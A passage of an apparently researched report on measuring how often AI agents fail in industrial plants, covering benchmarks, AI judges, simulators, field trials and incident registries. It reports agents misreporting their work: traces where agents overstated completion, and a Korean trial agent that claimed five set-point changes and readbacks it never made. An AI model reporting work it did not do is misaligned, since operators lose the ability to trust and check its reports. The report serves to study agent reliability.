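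The language model llama-4-maverick scores each trace on whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data and verified its result. With step-by-step coordination, gpt-4.1 completed 65% of tasks, the most of the seven models. With a plan written in advance, it completed only 38%, and no model exceeded 46%. Llama-4-maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66% when the specialised agents could ask the coordinator for clarification. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

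The traces are more informative than the totals. An automated analysis of 881 traces found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed and 160 in which it recovered poorly from an error. A maintenance agent's false report of completion may be worse than an obvious failure, because nobody looks for the missing work.

These scores depend on the judge. Patel and colleagues compared candidate judges with four experts on 40 tasks. Gpt-4.1 agreed with the experts 69% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

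κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would have produced about 45% agreement. The model llama-4-maverick was chosen because it matched the experts much better, but it was also one of the models being tested.

An imperfect judge can still rank agents that fail a third of the time. It can't measure a low failure rate. Suppose a judge is wrong in 10% of cases, whether the agent has succeeded or failed, and the agent really fails in 1% of its tasks. The judge would report a failure rate of

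0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 10.8%

Nearly all reported failures would be the judge's mistakes. To show a failure rate below 1%, a plant needs either a fixed check of the result or an expert who reviews every reported failure and a sample of the successes.

Patel and colleagues also argue that industry should use all-of-k success, but their main results use k = 1, which is the ordinary success rate. They ran the judge five times on each trace to steady its scores, but scoring the same trace repeatedly doesn't show whether the agent would succeed five times.

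Success also varied greatly between types of equipment. Patel and colleagues tested agents on another 162 scenarios that were not published with the original set. The agents solved nearly all of the 42 based on a system in production use, but only four of the 15 (26.7%) about faults in a metro train's compressor. With so few scenarios, the true rate for similar questions could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. A plant with compressors would learn little from the 65% success rate for cooling equipment.

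*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) reports that the version of AssetOpsBench on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had grown to 467 scenarios by May 2026. The additions include 120 scenarios on monitoring rules, 88 on failure modes and 75 on predicting failures and remaining life. An AssetOpsBench score is therefore hard to interpret without the version and the number of scenarios.

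### What the agent can see

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru kept the questions but changed how the agents accessed the data. They used an earlier release with 139 scenarios, on which GPT-4 had scored 65%. In the original benchmark, the model searches separate documents and tables and has to count events and combine records itself. They put the same information into a knowledge graph, a database that stores equipment, sensors and events as linked items. The model only had to write a query, and the database did the counting. GPT-4's score rose to 82–83%.

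Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also report 99% without a language model, but that figure is not comparable because they wrote rules by hand for the benchmark's families of questions. Of the 139 answers, 86 came from queries to the graph and 53 from rules with the necessary knowledge built in. The rules would have to be rewritten for another benchmark, and they call the 99% a ceiling.

The gain of 17 percentage points is more useful, although the two researchers work for the company behind the database. It suggests that many apparent failures of reasoning were failures to find or count records. But the model still solved only 40% of the 20 scenarios that needed several agents, because 12 of them required forecasts or anomaly detection, which a database query can't provide.

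Researchers at RISE, Sweden's state research institute, had AI agents monitor a simulated timber kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. A humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings. None of the models identified the fault, and the timber was damaged without any alarm, according to the trade magazine Elektroniktidningen.

Drift is difficult to detect because a control loop can hide it. If a humidity sensor reads five points too high, the controller removes moisture until the reading matches the set point. The screen then shows the target humidity while the wood dries too fast. To notice the error, an agent would need a second source besides the reading, such as the wood's moisture content or the controller's output. *From Detection to Action* notes that process faults often have subtle symptoms that depend on the state of the plant.

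The monitor in *OperAItor* has such a second source, because it tracks the controllers' outputs along with 34 process measurements. It confirmed that a pressure sensor was biased within a minute, but took 8.5 minutes to confirm that a valve was gradually degrading. Joakim Eriksson, who built the kiln simulator, told Elektroniktidningen that an agent is only as good as the information its tools give it. RISE is working on adding descriptions to each reading, such as where the sensor is and which values are plausible. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a kiln but may be a serious fault in a cooling system.

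The kiln result is a useful warning, but it isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. Elektroniktidningen names neither the models nor the number of runs, and RISE does not seem to have published a fuller account. If the agents failed in three out of three runs, one could be 95% confident only that they miss this fault at least 37% of the time. If they failed in 30 out of 30, that figure would rise to 90%. More results may follow, since the project runs until April 2029 with SEK 11.82 million in public funding, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*.

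### A test harness for a mine

A plant needs a repeatable way to run such tests on its own equipment. Guerin and colleagues have designed a six-part harness for the control centre of an open-pit mine. The example below, in which heavy rain closes a haul road, shows how the parts would work together.

A task generator first produces the scenario and controlled variations of it. In one version, only the road closes. In a second version, two trucks are also out of service. The planned library covers weather, failures of critical equipment, production drifting off target during a shift, replanning under uncertainty, and deliberate attempts to confuse the agent.

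A simulated control centre supplies the truck records, equipment readings and rainfall data that the agent would normally receive. If the mine has a digital twin, the twin can supply this data instead. Tool emulators replace the software that the agent calls. Some always return the same response, so any difference between two runs comes from the agent. Others are built to give faulty responses, such as a report of no rain during a downpour or text with hidden instructions.

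While the agent works, a trace logger records every call with its content, duration, cost and any safety warning. Fixed rules are then applied wherever possible, for example to check whether the agent sent a truck down the closed road. An AI judge assesses the rest, and people decide the ambiguous cases. A scorecard reports the result, the steps the agent took, coordination between agents, safety, cost and auditability. The pass marks depend on the autonomy mode.

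Dispatchers and superintendents would label a set of cases, and the researchers would measure how well these experts agree. The researchers would then adjust the automatic judges to match the experts, and repeat the process as they add scenarios. Agreement between the experts matters because no judge can be more accurate than the labels it is calibrated to.

Guerin and colleagues have not built the harness and are still assembling the scenarios with site staff. They acknowledge that the choice of scenarios could bias the results. Experts at one mine will probably think of failures they have already seen there. Once the harness works, they plan to compare the agents with human dispatchers on scenarios based on real data, a comparison that *OperAItor* lacks.

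### More runs, harder inputs and harsher surroundings

Manufacturers often test a component under more heat or load than in normal use, so that it fails within weeks instead of years. Pan and colleagues describe three similar ways to accelerate tests of AI systems.

Testers can use a simulator to put years' worth of demands on an agent in a few days. The demands have to differ, though, because running 100 recorded faults 30 times each still tests the agent on only 100 faults.

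Testers can also make the inputs harder by corrupting them or including more of the difficult cases. If only 30 of a plant's 3,000 demands concern a damaged pump, they provide little evidence about how often the agent misses faults. A test with 1,500 damaged and 1,500 healthy pumps gives the agent 50 times as many chances to miss a fault and cuts the statistical uncertainty about the miss rate to about a seventh. The overall failure rate in this test would be misleading, so the plant should calculate separate rates for damaged and healthy pumps and weight them by their real proportions.

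The third option is to make the environment harsher, with failing tools, changed data formats or bad weather. The fault tests on general benchmarks did this by making tool calls time out or return empty responses. Pan and colleagues cite *AgentChaos*, which disrupted the web traffic of agent systems and found that reliability depended on the software around the agent as well as the model. A plant should therefore test the complete system it intends to use.

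Injected faults can also show how one error leads to another. In a study that Pan and colleagues summarise, researchers introduced errors into a simulated self-driving car's software for detecting objects and determining its own position. They modelled each module's error rate as

own error rate + errors triggered by the other modules

This model fitted the data better than one that treated the modules as independent. The researchers could separate the two terms because they knew which errors they had introduced. In a pump agent, the same method could show how often a wrong vibration reading leads to a wrong diagnosis, and how often that diagnosis leads to an unnecessary repair.

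Engineers can often convert the results of accelerated tests on components to normal conditions. They know, for example, how heat speeds up the ageing of many materials. Nobody has a comparable rule for how much more often an agent fails when 20% of its tool calls go wrong instead of 0.1%. A plant could test at 20%, 10% and 5% and see whether failures fall in proportion. If they do, an estimate for lower rates is at least reasonable. If the agent rarely fails at rates up to 10% but fails often at 20%, the result at 20% is almost no use for estimating failures in normal operation.

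Pan and colleagues conclude that most recent studies of agents can't yet support estimates of failure rates, because they use simulated tasks or faults the researchers devised. Observations from real use are needed to confirm that the same failures occur there.

### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator can estimate how often an agent fails when a particular fault occurs, but not how often that fault occurs. The plant needs both:

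failure rate = sum over all faults of (share of demands with that fault × agent's failure rate on it)

*OperAItor* shows how much the shares of different faults matter. Suppose an agent's five stops occur in the four scenarios with lost condenser cooling and one of the other 16, so that it fails in 25% of the benchmark's scenarios. In a real plant, the same agent would fail in about 7% of faults if lost cooling made up 1% of them, and in about 53% if it made up half.

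Maintenance records are the obvious source for these shares, but few are public. Patel and colleagues examined a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found only one with work orders or other operational context. Even a plant's own records may omit faults that an operator fixed without reporting them, and a few years of data can't give a precise frequency for an event that happens once a decade.

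Simulators also leave out plant behaviour that nobody has modelled. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 178 automatic tests of their software, including material and energy balance checks. The tests support the calculations but can't show that the model matches a working plant. The simulated reaction is hypothetical, although industrial plants make acetone this way in the gas phase at much higher temperatures.

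Measuring real behaviour well enough to model it can take an impractical amount of data. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* describes an experiment at KTH, a university in Stockholm, with an agent that responds to intruders in a plant's network. The agent uses reinforcement learning, not a language model. Researchers built a software copy of a small network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks, and attacked it repeatedly for 14 days.

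They recorded network traffic in 40,000 periods of 30 seconds. Modelling how traffic depends on the full state of the network would have needed about 100 million measurements, which would take 95 years at the same pace, so they modelled only how it depends on the attacker's current action. The agent uses six traffic counts to estimate how far an intruder has got, then decides whether to reset a computer or a water-tank process.

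The best version performed almost as well as an agent that could see the complete state of the network. But it used a built-in description of the attacker's behavior, and a real attacker may behave differently. According to Help Net Security, the researchers did not study whether the model works for other networks or attacks. A needless reset can also interrupt production, but they left operational safety to future work. They plan to continue on an industrial testbed, which would include real equipment.

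People are even harder to simulate. A program can approve every proposal after two minutes or reject a fixed share of them, but a real engineer may be on the phone when the request arrives, or approve it without reading because the last 50 were right. She may also change the set point herself while the agent is working out its answer. In approval mode, this behaviour is part of the system, so a test has to include real operators, even if the plant is simulated.

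### Measuring the gap

A plant can measure how far its simulator is from reality by replaying past events in it. The plant should choose these events before anyone sees how the agent performs, and include minor faults and uneventful days. A set of only memorable breakdowns would mostly test the agent on faults with obvious symptoms.

For each event, engineers set the simulator to the recorded starting conditions and repeat what the operators did. If the real cooling system took seven minutes to reach its pressure limit and the simulated one takes twelve, an agent tested in the simulator has five more minutes than it would have had in the real event.

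The agent then diagnoses each event twice, once from the recording and once from the simulated version. If it gets 45 of 50 events right in simulation but only 38 from the recordings, the simulated events are too easy. Examining the events where the results differ shows why. For example, the real data may contain gaps, noise or a mislabelled sensor that the simulator leaves out.

Engineers can use a recording of a past event to test an agent's diagnosis, but not the effect of its actions. If the agent starts the standby pump 20 minutes before the operator did, the recorded pressure will still fall as it did originally. Engineers therefore still need the simulator to judge actions, so they should first check that it reproduces the original event.

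The last step is to predict, before a trial, how many times the agent will fail. The plant combines the simulated failure rates with its best estimate of how often each fault occurs and writes down the result. Suppose it predicts four failures in the pump agent's 3,000 demands, and the agent then fails 12 times. If failures are independent and the prediction was right, 12 or more failures would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. Six or more would occur in about 21% of trials, so six failures would not have been surprising.

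Twelve failures instead of four suggest that the simulator underestimates the failure rate by a factor of three, with a 95% range of about 1.5 to 5. The plant could multiply future predictions by that factor, but only for the same version of the agent and a similar mix of faults. Finding out what caused the eight extra failures would be more useful. If six of them involve one type of sensor, engineers can correct the model of that sensor and test the simulator's next prediction against new events.

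## Trials and long-running use in working plants

Only a trial in a working plant can show whether a simulator's prediction was right. The published trials of language-model agents are short or lack a count of failures in the field. Some learned controllers, which adjust a fixed set of valves or cooling equipment, have run for years, but their published records have many of the same gaps.

### What the Eramet pilot recorded

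The Eramet mining pilot ran from 7 April to 30 June 2026. The agents were active on 31 days, and the language models cost USD 19.63 in total. Guerin and colleagues report four queries in detail: a weekly performance review, a monthly review, a five-week trend analysis and a diagnosis of one machine. The median query took 90 seconds and cost USD 0.36.

They state that these figures are observations, not an evaluation. They had no baseline and no reference answers, no expert graded the results, and the health and safety rule checks were not yet active. The other agents could not reach the agent that forecasts haulage capacity in this set-up, so the pilot provides no evidence about it.

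| Question | What the record contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What does an answer cost? | USD 0.28–0.42 for four queries | Staff time spent checking |
| How long does it take? | 70–130 seconds for four queries | Times for all the other queries |
| How often is it wrong? | Nothing | A failure definition and graded answers |
| Would it give the same answer again? | Nothing | Repeated queries |
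| Do dispatchers decide better with it? | Nothing | Similar decisions made without it |
| Does it respect safety rules? | Nothing | Active rule checks and a count of blocked actions |

Even the response times are incomplete. Guerin and colleagues want agents judged by a high percentile, such as the time within which 95% of answers arrive. Four random queries would have an 81% chance of all being answered faster than that. A sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the slowest 5%. The pilot handled an estimated 40 to 70 queries, so publishing every response time would have helped a lot.

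The other gaps would also be cheap to fill. The prototype logs its calls, so superintendents could presumably still grade the answers. If they found 5 errors in 55 answers, the error rate would be 9%, with a 95% range of 3% to 20%. Even this imprecise estimate would help Eramet decide whether a longer trial was worthwhile. Measuring consistency by asking the same 55 questions five times each would cost about USD 100.

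### Language models closer to the equipment

Two gas power plants use an assistant from GE Vernova, which makes power-plant controllers. After a trip (an automatic emergency shutdown), an engineer can ask the assistant which conditions could have triggered it. Software searches a map of the plant's control logic, and a language model explains the result. The system can read alarms and archived data but cannot write to the control system.

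In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) describe an earlier version of the assistant in which an agent planned its own searches. In the version now in use, the assistant matches each request to one of eight fixed operations, sometimes with the model's help, and ordinary software does the searching. They compared the two designs on 40 generated questions, each asked three times.

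| | Agent plans its searches | Fixed operations |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score | 85% | 94% |
| Overlap of retrieved items between runs | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| 95th percentile of response time | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |

A language model graded the answers, so the scores are rough. The overlap and response times do not depend on its grading, and both are much better with the fixed operations. GE Vernova improved reliability by making the system less of an agent, which is sensible when engineers can list all the useful operations in advance.

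The only field evidence is one replayed trip from October 2025. The assistant traced the trip signal to a mismatch between a valve's commanded and measured positions. A separate program then found in the archive that the command had dropped from 100 to 40 while the valve stayed near 97. Site rules prevent usage data from leaving the plants, so Fu and Gabriel give no failure rate or response times from the field. They plan to develop local measurements that protect the plants' data. A plant could count questions and failures on site and release only the totals.

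*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a trial in South Korea that let agents change set points on a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant, which several research groups use daily, supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In 14 live runs, an agent had to raise either the chamber's temperature or the dew point of the air leaving it. Every command passed through a separate safety layer, which allowed one set point per run.

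The agents reached the target range in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, the chamber started unusually warm, and nobody knows whether the target was achievable. The trial had no comparison runs with an operator or a simple rule, so it does not show that the task needed a language model.

The failure rate of this trial depends entirely on the failure definition:

- If missing the target counts as a failure, 2 of 14 runs failed (14%).
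- If reporting a set-point change that never happened counts, at least 4 of 14 did (29%).
- If each refused command counts, 25 of 61 commands failed (41%).

The last figure is harsh, because the agents had to learn which set point they could change by having commands refused. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water set point, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting along with the supply-air temperature. The false reports are more worrying. In one run, the agent issued no commands for over three hours but reported five changes, and it claimed to have read back the values for four of them. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log should be the official record.

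### Learned controllers with longer records

Like the controllers at the Fadhili gas plant, these systems don't reason in language, so their failure rates would not apply to language-model agents. They are still useful here because they have acted on physical processes for much longer.

At the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. A controller from Yokogawa, an automation company, took over in 2022 and has run for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a Google controller that has adjusted data-centre cooling every five minutes. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru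 and colleagues, 2022) reports how DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested a related controller in two sets of commercial buildings. Liveline, a US company, has run controllers in car-parts factories since 2023. Its staff describe them in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026).

All four act automatically within limits, and operators can return to conventional control.

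| System | Published period | Failures | Interventions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | 35 days, then over four years | "No model-related problems", without a definition | None in the first 35 days, no later count | Earlier manual control |
| Google data centres | Nine months | No count | No count | Performance before AI control |
| Trane cooling plants | Three months each | Limits exceeded about as often as under the old controller | No count | Old controller on alternate days |
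| Liveline factories | Since 2023 | No safety incidents attributed to AI | 23% of 15 control policies overridden in one trial | Conventional control and a simulation |

The 35 days at ENEOS amount to 840 hours. By the zero-failure formula, a run of that length without a takeover is consistent with a true rate of one takeover every 12 days. Operators' reluctance to stop the AI without permission may also have kept the number of takeovers at zero. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop it.

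Four years is about 35,000 hours, but those hours cannot simply go into the same formula. Yokogawa (2023) wrote in a joint release with ENEOS that the same control model could remain in use after a maintenance shutdown. According to the later case study, a new version started in April 2022, after such a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but it is unclear how many hours each version ran. The figures also come from the plant's owner and its supplier, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. The reported 40% cut in steam use is relative to earlier manual control, so other changes at the plant could account for part of it.

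Google began by having staff carry out an AI's recommendations for cooling its data centers. These cut cooling energy by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). When the AI controlled cooling directly, the improvement on the historical baseline grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. The baselines may differ, and Google deliberately kept the automatic system within narrower limits, so the lower figure does not mean that automatic control worked worse. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings elsewhere.

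Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including discarding actions in which the AI has low confidence and switching automatically to a neutral state after a breach. They don't report how many times each mechanism was triggered, which would have been the most useful reliability figure. There is also some doubt about the type of controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to it.

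The Liveline figures come from the company's internal dashboards. Gu and colleagues report that the AI kept processes 10–25% further inside their limits than conventional control, relative to normal variation. They compared the methods on "identical production runs", but a factory can make each run only once, so at least some of these results must be simulated. They say they simulated the case without control. The override figure also has a problem, because 23% of 15 policies is not a whole number.

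That figure comes from a six-month trial in which Liveline stopped penalising policies that departed from the operators' usual settings. Liveline normally gives this penalty half the weight when choosing a policy. The penalty probably reduces overrides, but partly by favouring controllers that act like the operators, so a low override rate at Liveline is weak evidence that the AI's settings are right.

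### Six stages of a trial

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) suggests that agents could start by advising on non-critical matters before plants give them control. A plant can make this transition in six stages, each adding something the previous one lacked.

| Stage | Comparison | Data gained | Move on when | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Confirmed causes | Missed faults, false alarms, consistency | Error rates are below the set limits | Events nobody recorded |
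| Hardware in the loop | Required response of the real controller | Blocked commands, delays, fallbacks | All forbidden commands are blocked and all planned fallbacks work | The real process |
| Shadow mode | Operators' decisions, reviewed by experts | Errors per live demand | Enough varied demands support the target rate | Effects of the agent's decisions |
| Suggestion | Periods without the agent | Advice accepted and rejected, time to decide | Decisions improve and staff catch most wrong advice | Effects of rejected advice |
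| Approval | Periods with suggestions only | Corrections, failed or outdated commands | Commands match what staff approved | Behaviour without review |
| Automatic, for reversible tasks | Periods under normal control | Limit breaches, interventions, recovery times | Each new task passes its own trial | Rare events and later versions |

The plant should set the limits before each stage begins. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on an agent may decide afterwards that whatever the agent achieved was good enough.

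Replay tests depend on hiding the answer from the agents. Joo and Kim built nine tasks from their plant's records and cut off the measurements and control history at the time of each task. They also ran the diagnosis tasks without the journal entries on the incident, to check whether the agents were looking up the answer. Removing those entries changed the average score by less than 0.01, mainly because the agents had hardly ever searched the journal. Access to information must be controlled for the judges too, and the researchers had to replace one AI judge that had had access to their notes.

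Old incidents may also be hard to replay. For two of the four incidents, the plant's database no longer held the measurements, so the researchers reconstructed them from values in the journal. A plant that plans to test agents next year should stop deleting its detailed sensor data now.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the plant's real controller to a simulated process, which supplies its sensor signals and receives its commands. For the pump agent, they could lock out the standby pump, cut the network connection halfway through a switch-over, and restart the controller while a command is waiting. This finds faults that a replay can't, such as a command that arrives twice. In the Korean trial, two commands referred to set points that the plant didn't expose for writing. A hardware-in-the-loop test could reveal this mistake without risk to equipment.

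### What shadow mode leaves out

In shadow mode, the agent works on live plant data, but its decisions go into a log and nobody carries them out. Faults occur at their real rate, and sensors fail in their usual ways. The agent can't look up the answer, because nobody knows it yet.

Suppose the pump agent handles 500 demands in a month and agrees with the operators on 460. Experts should examine the 40 disagreements, since the operators may have been wrong. They should also check a random sample of the agreements, because agent and operators may have missed the same damaged bearing.

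The log cannot show how the plant would have responded to the agent's actions. Suppose the cooling-water temperature starts to rise at 14:00. The agent decides to start the standby pump at once, but the operator waits until 14:20. If the pump's outlet valve was jammed at 14:00, the agent's plan would have failed, but the log would not show this.

The problem grows with each decision. At 14:05, the agent reads a temperature that is still rising, perhaps only because nobody carried out its first decision. It may then recommend reducing production, which would have been unnecessary if the standby had started. After an hour, the agent may be responding to a situation that its earlier decisions would have prevented.

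The cooling project shows that passive records can be misleading. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings never changed. A model trained on that history predicted energy use well without using the settings at all, so it couldn't help choose them. Because the effect of an action can only be learned by carrying it out, Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data from periods when their AI was in control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

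### Alternating periods with and without the agent

It is also hard to separate the agent's effect from other changes. If energy use falls after a plant introduces an agent in September, cooler weather may be the reason. Luo and colleagues therefore switched between the AI and the old controller every day for three months at each site. Both controllers ran in similar weather, and because a week has an odd number of days, each ran on any given weekday every other week.

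They then dropped the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's settings still affected the building. They sorted the remaining hours into groups by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within the same group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

An example with invented figures shows why the second correction matters.

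| | Old controller | AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power in cool hours | 100 kW | 88 kW | 12% |
| Average power in hot hours | 200 kW | 190 kW | 5% |
| Share of hours that were hot | 40% | 60% | |
| Overall average power | 140 kW | 149 kW | −7% |

The AI saves energy in both hot and cool weather, but its overall average is worse because it happened to run on more hot days. Comparing results within each type of weather gives a saving of 8.5%, if hot and cool hours are equally common over the whole trial.

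The actual savings were about 9% and 13%. This is much better evidence than a comparison with last year, particularly since engineers had tuned the old controller before the test. But the AI saved less at high temperatures and loads, and the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the figures may not hold for a full year. Daily retraining and several software fixes also changed the controller during the trials, so the results average the performance of a series of versions.

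To test a pump agent in suggestion mode, the plant could use it for one week in each pair, chosen at random so that the agent's weeks do not always coincide with the same crew or production plan. The plant could then compare how long a correct diagnosis took after the first abnormal reading, and how many unnecessary repairs were made, in weeks with and without the agent.

Water temperatures settle within two hours, but other effects last longer. If the agent runs a pump too hard on Monday, the extra wear may cause a failure on Tuesday, when the operators are in charge. Operators also carry over what they learn from the agent. Google's operators learned from their system's recommendations to spread the cooling load across more machines, and they would presumably have done the same on days without it. The comparison would then underestimate the agent's contribution. Using separate crews reduces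 this problem, but the plant would have to allow for differences in their skill.

Dropping the hours after a handover is also wrong for a safety assessment. The switch between agent and operator may be the most dangerous moment of the day, so the plant should count failures during handovers separately.

Alternation works best for things a plant can measure every day, such as energy use, and is slow for comparing rare failures. Suppose operators alone misdiagnose 0.8% of pump faults and the agent halves this to 0.4%. The plant would need about 5,800 faults diagnosed with the agent and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 500 faults a month, that would take almost two years.

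### From advice to automatic action

At ENEOS, operators spent six months reviewing the AI's recommendations and entering the accepted settings by hand. If the AI made recommendations as often as they had adjusted the valves, the operators would have accepted or rejected about 17,500 recommendations. Neither Yokogawa nor Control Global reports how many they rejected, why, or whether their decisions were right.

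Suggestion mode can also be too much work. Google's operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked for the same savings without it. Their complaint was reasonable, but it isn't evidence that an agent can do without checks. A plant could move to approval mode for routine actions and keep suggestion mode for the rest.

Approval mode adds a new kind of failure because the plant can change while a request is waiting. Suppose the agent asks at 14:00 to start the standby pump, a mechanic locks out the pump at 14:10, and the engineer approves the request at 14:25. Starting the pump is now dangerous, even though the request was right when the agent made it. The software should check the conditions again just before it sends a command and cancel the request if they have changed.

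For automatic mode, Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its permissions like those of untrusted software. The Korean safety layer is a practical example. It checks whether the set point is on the permitted list, whether the value is within range and whether a person has recently changed something. It also limits the size and frequency of changes. After these checks, it writes the value, reads it back and logs the result.

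The first automatic task should be easy to reverse and come up often. The ENEOS valves needed adjusting nearly 100 times a day, so evidence accumulated quickly. If a pump agent switches to a standby twice a month, a year of automatic operation provides only 24 switches. Requesting extra vibration readings is a better first task, though success at it is little evidence that the agent can switch pumps safely.

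A new version of the agent has to go through the early stages again, and it can run in shadow mode beside the old one. Frequent updates need an automatic test. Before each new version of the cooling controller went live, Luo and colleagues checked its predictions against a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra energy used by running too many chillers at low load. At Liveline, 78% of retrained models pass such tests. These tests can reject a version that no longer gets right something engineers knew to check, but finding other new faults still takes time in shadow mode and in service.

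## Who records failures, and who must report them

A plant that took an agent through all six stages would have the kind of failure record that the published trials lack. Other plants could learn from that record only if the plant or its supplier released it, which rarely happens. There are several plausible reasons, but not all are supported by evidence.

### Why operating records stay private

Confidentiality is the best-supported explanation for the lack of figures. The two gas power plants that use GE Vernova's assistant don't let usage data leave the site, and Pan and colleagues say that detailed field data is often proprietary. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from documents published by Anthropic or OpenAI, and only two more that companies shared anonymously. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident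 Analysis for AI Agents* that public reports also leave out sensitive material that would help to explain an incident, such as the agent's reasoning. A plant's records would also contain set points and production rates, which competitors could use.

This problem is older than AI. According to the textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, large manufacturers and utilities keep failure data on ordinary equipment to themselves, and collection of such data peaked in the 1980s.

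Control of the logs is often split between the supplier, which may hold the agent's reasoning text and version history, and the plant, which holds the vibration readings and the repair record. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar gap, in which companies that deploy agents often monitor their own systems but may not see the effects elsewhere, for example when one agent passes harmful instructions to another. Split control explains why records are incomplete, but nobody seems to have measured how often it prevents a plant from publishing them.

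Liability and lack of reward may also discourage plants from recording failures, though these effects are unmeasured. If a plant writes down that its agent ordered the wrong repair, an injured mechanic's lawyer may later ask for that document. The plant also pays to collect the records, while other plants get much of the benefit.

Pan and colleagues list the lack of a shared failure definition among the main challenges of the field. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the EU's legal definition of a serious AI incident because many of its terms are vague or undefined. But the lack of a shared definition better explains why nobody can combine failure records than why nobody publishes them. For example, Joo and Kim's trial in South Korea gives three different failure rates depending on the definition, and a plant could publish all three.

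The same reasons may also keep successful deployments out of reviews such as the one by Henkel and colleagues.

### What a useful record contains

Pan and colleagues say the field lacks a repository that links each failure to the amount of use and the circumstances in which it happened. The table shows what an entry for the pump agent might look like, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
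| Failure | Reported outer-race damage in a sound bearing (false alarm, item 3 of the failure definition) |
| Exposure so far | Demand 1,160, tool call 5,803 and operating hour 1,694 of this version |
| Conditions | Cooling-water pump 2, 1,480 revolutions per minute, approval mode |
| Versions | Agent 4, language model of 9 December, prompt 17, manual edition 6 |
| Information and tools | Read the vibration of pump 2 but the shaft speed of pump 3 |
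| Memory | No stored notes read or changed |
| Permissions | Could open work orders but not start or stop pumps; no blocked calls |
| Human intervention | Engineer approved the work order after 40 seconds, without changes |
| Effect and severity | Technician replaced a sound bearing; low severity, no loss of cooling |
| Discovery | Technician cut open the old bearing two days later |
| Corrective action | Engineers compare pump numbers by hand until version 5, which rejects requests that mix pumps |

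The entry shows why the diagnosis was wrong. The frequencies that indicate bearing damage rise with shaft speed, so the agent looked for damage at pump 3's frequencies, and an ordinary vibration of pump 2 happened to match. A log that recorded only "wrong diagnosis" would have suggested a problem with the language model, although a simple check in the surrounding software can prevent the error.

The plant can't calculate a failure rate from twelve such entries alone. It also needs monthly totals of demands, tool calls and operating hours for each version and autonomy mode, including months without a failure. These totals contain no information about the process itself, so they should be easier to release than the entries. Pan and colleagues accept that companies will protect sensitive content in the entries, as long as enough remains to reconstruct the event.

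### From a report to a tested repair

Reliability engineers use such entries in a loop called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). The technician reports that the bearing was sound. Engineers look for the cause and search the other entries for the same pattern. They change the agent, its tools or its permissions, then count failures again to see whether the change worked.

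The last step is the easiest to skip. Suppose five of version 4's 12 failures came from mixed-up pump numbers. Version 5 then handles another 3,000 demands with seven failures, none from mix-ups. If the repair had made no difference, each of the five mix-ups would have been equally likely under either version, and the chance of all five happening under version 4 would be 1/2⁵, or about 3%. This is fairly good evidence that the repair worked.

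The evidence that the agent has improved overall is much weaker. If both versions were equally reliable, a split at least as favourable as 12 failures before and seven after would occur about 18% of the time. The evidence for the repair is also a little weaker than the 3% figure suggests, because the engineers chose this kind of failure after seeing that it was common. They can test the repair directly by replaying each of the five old cases 30 times, which would take under four hours at 90 seconds per answer.

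If a plant changes the language model and the pump check at the same time, its engineers won't know which change affected failures. Pan and colleagues therefore want each failure record to include the model version, documents, tools and memory rules in use at the time, so that engineers can compare periods before and after a single change.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The closest thing to a shared record of agent failures contains no exposure data. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe this record in *The Agent Incident Registry*. It covers 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and news reports, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. Each record has a permanent number, a source and a supporting quotation.

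The registry separates real harm from demonstrations that harm was possible.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the vendor or by it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

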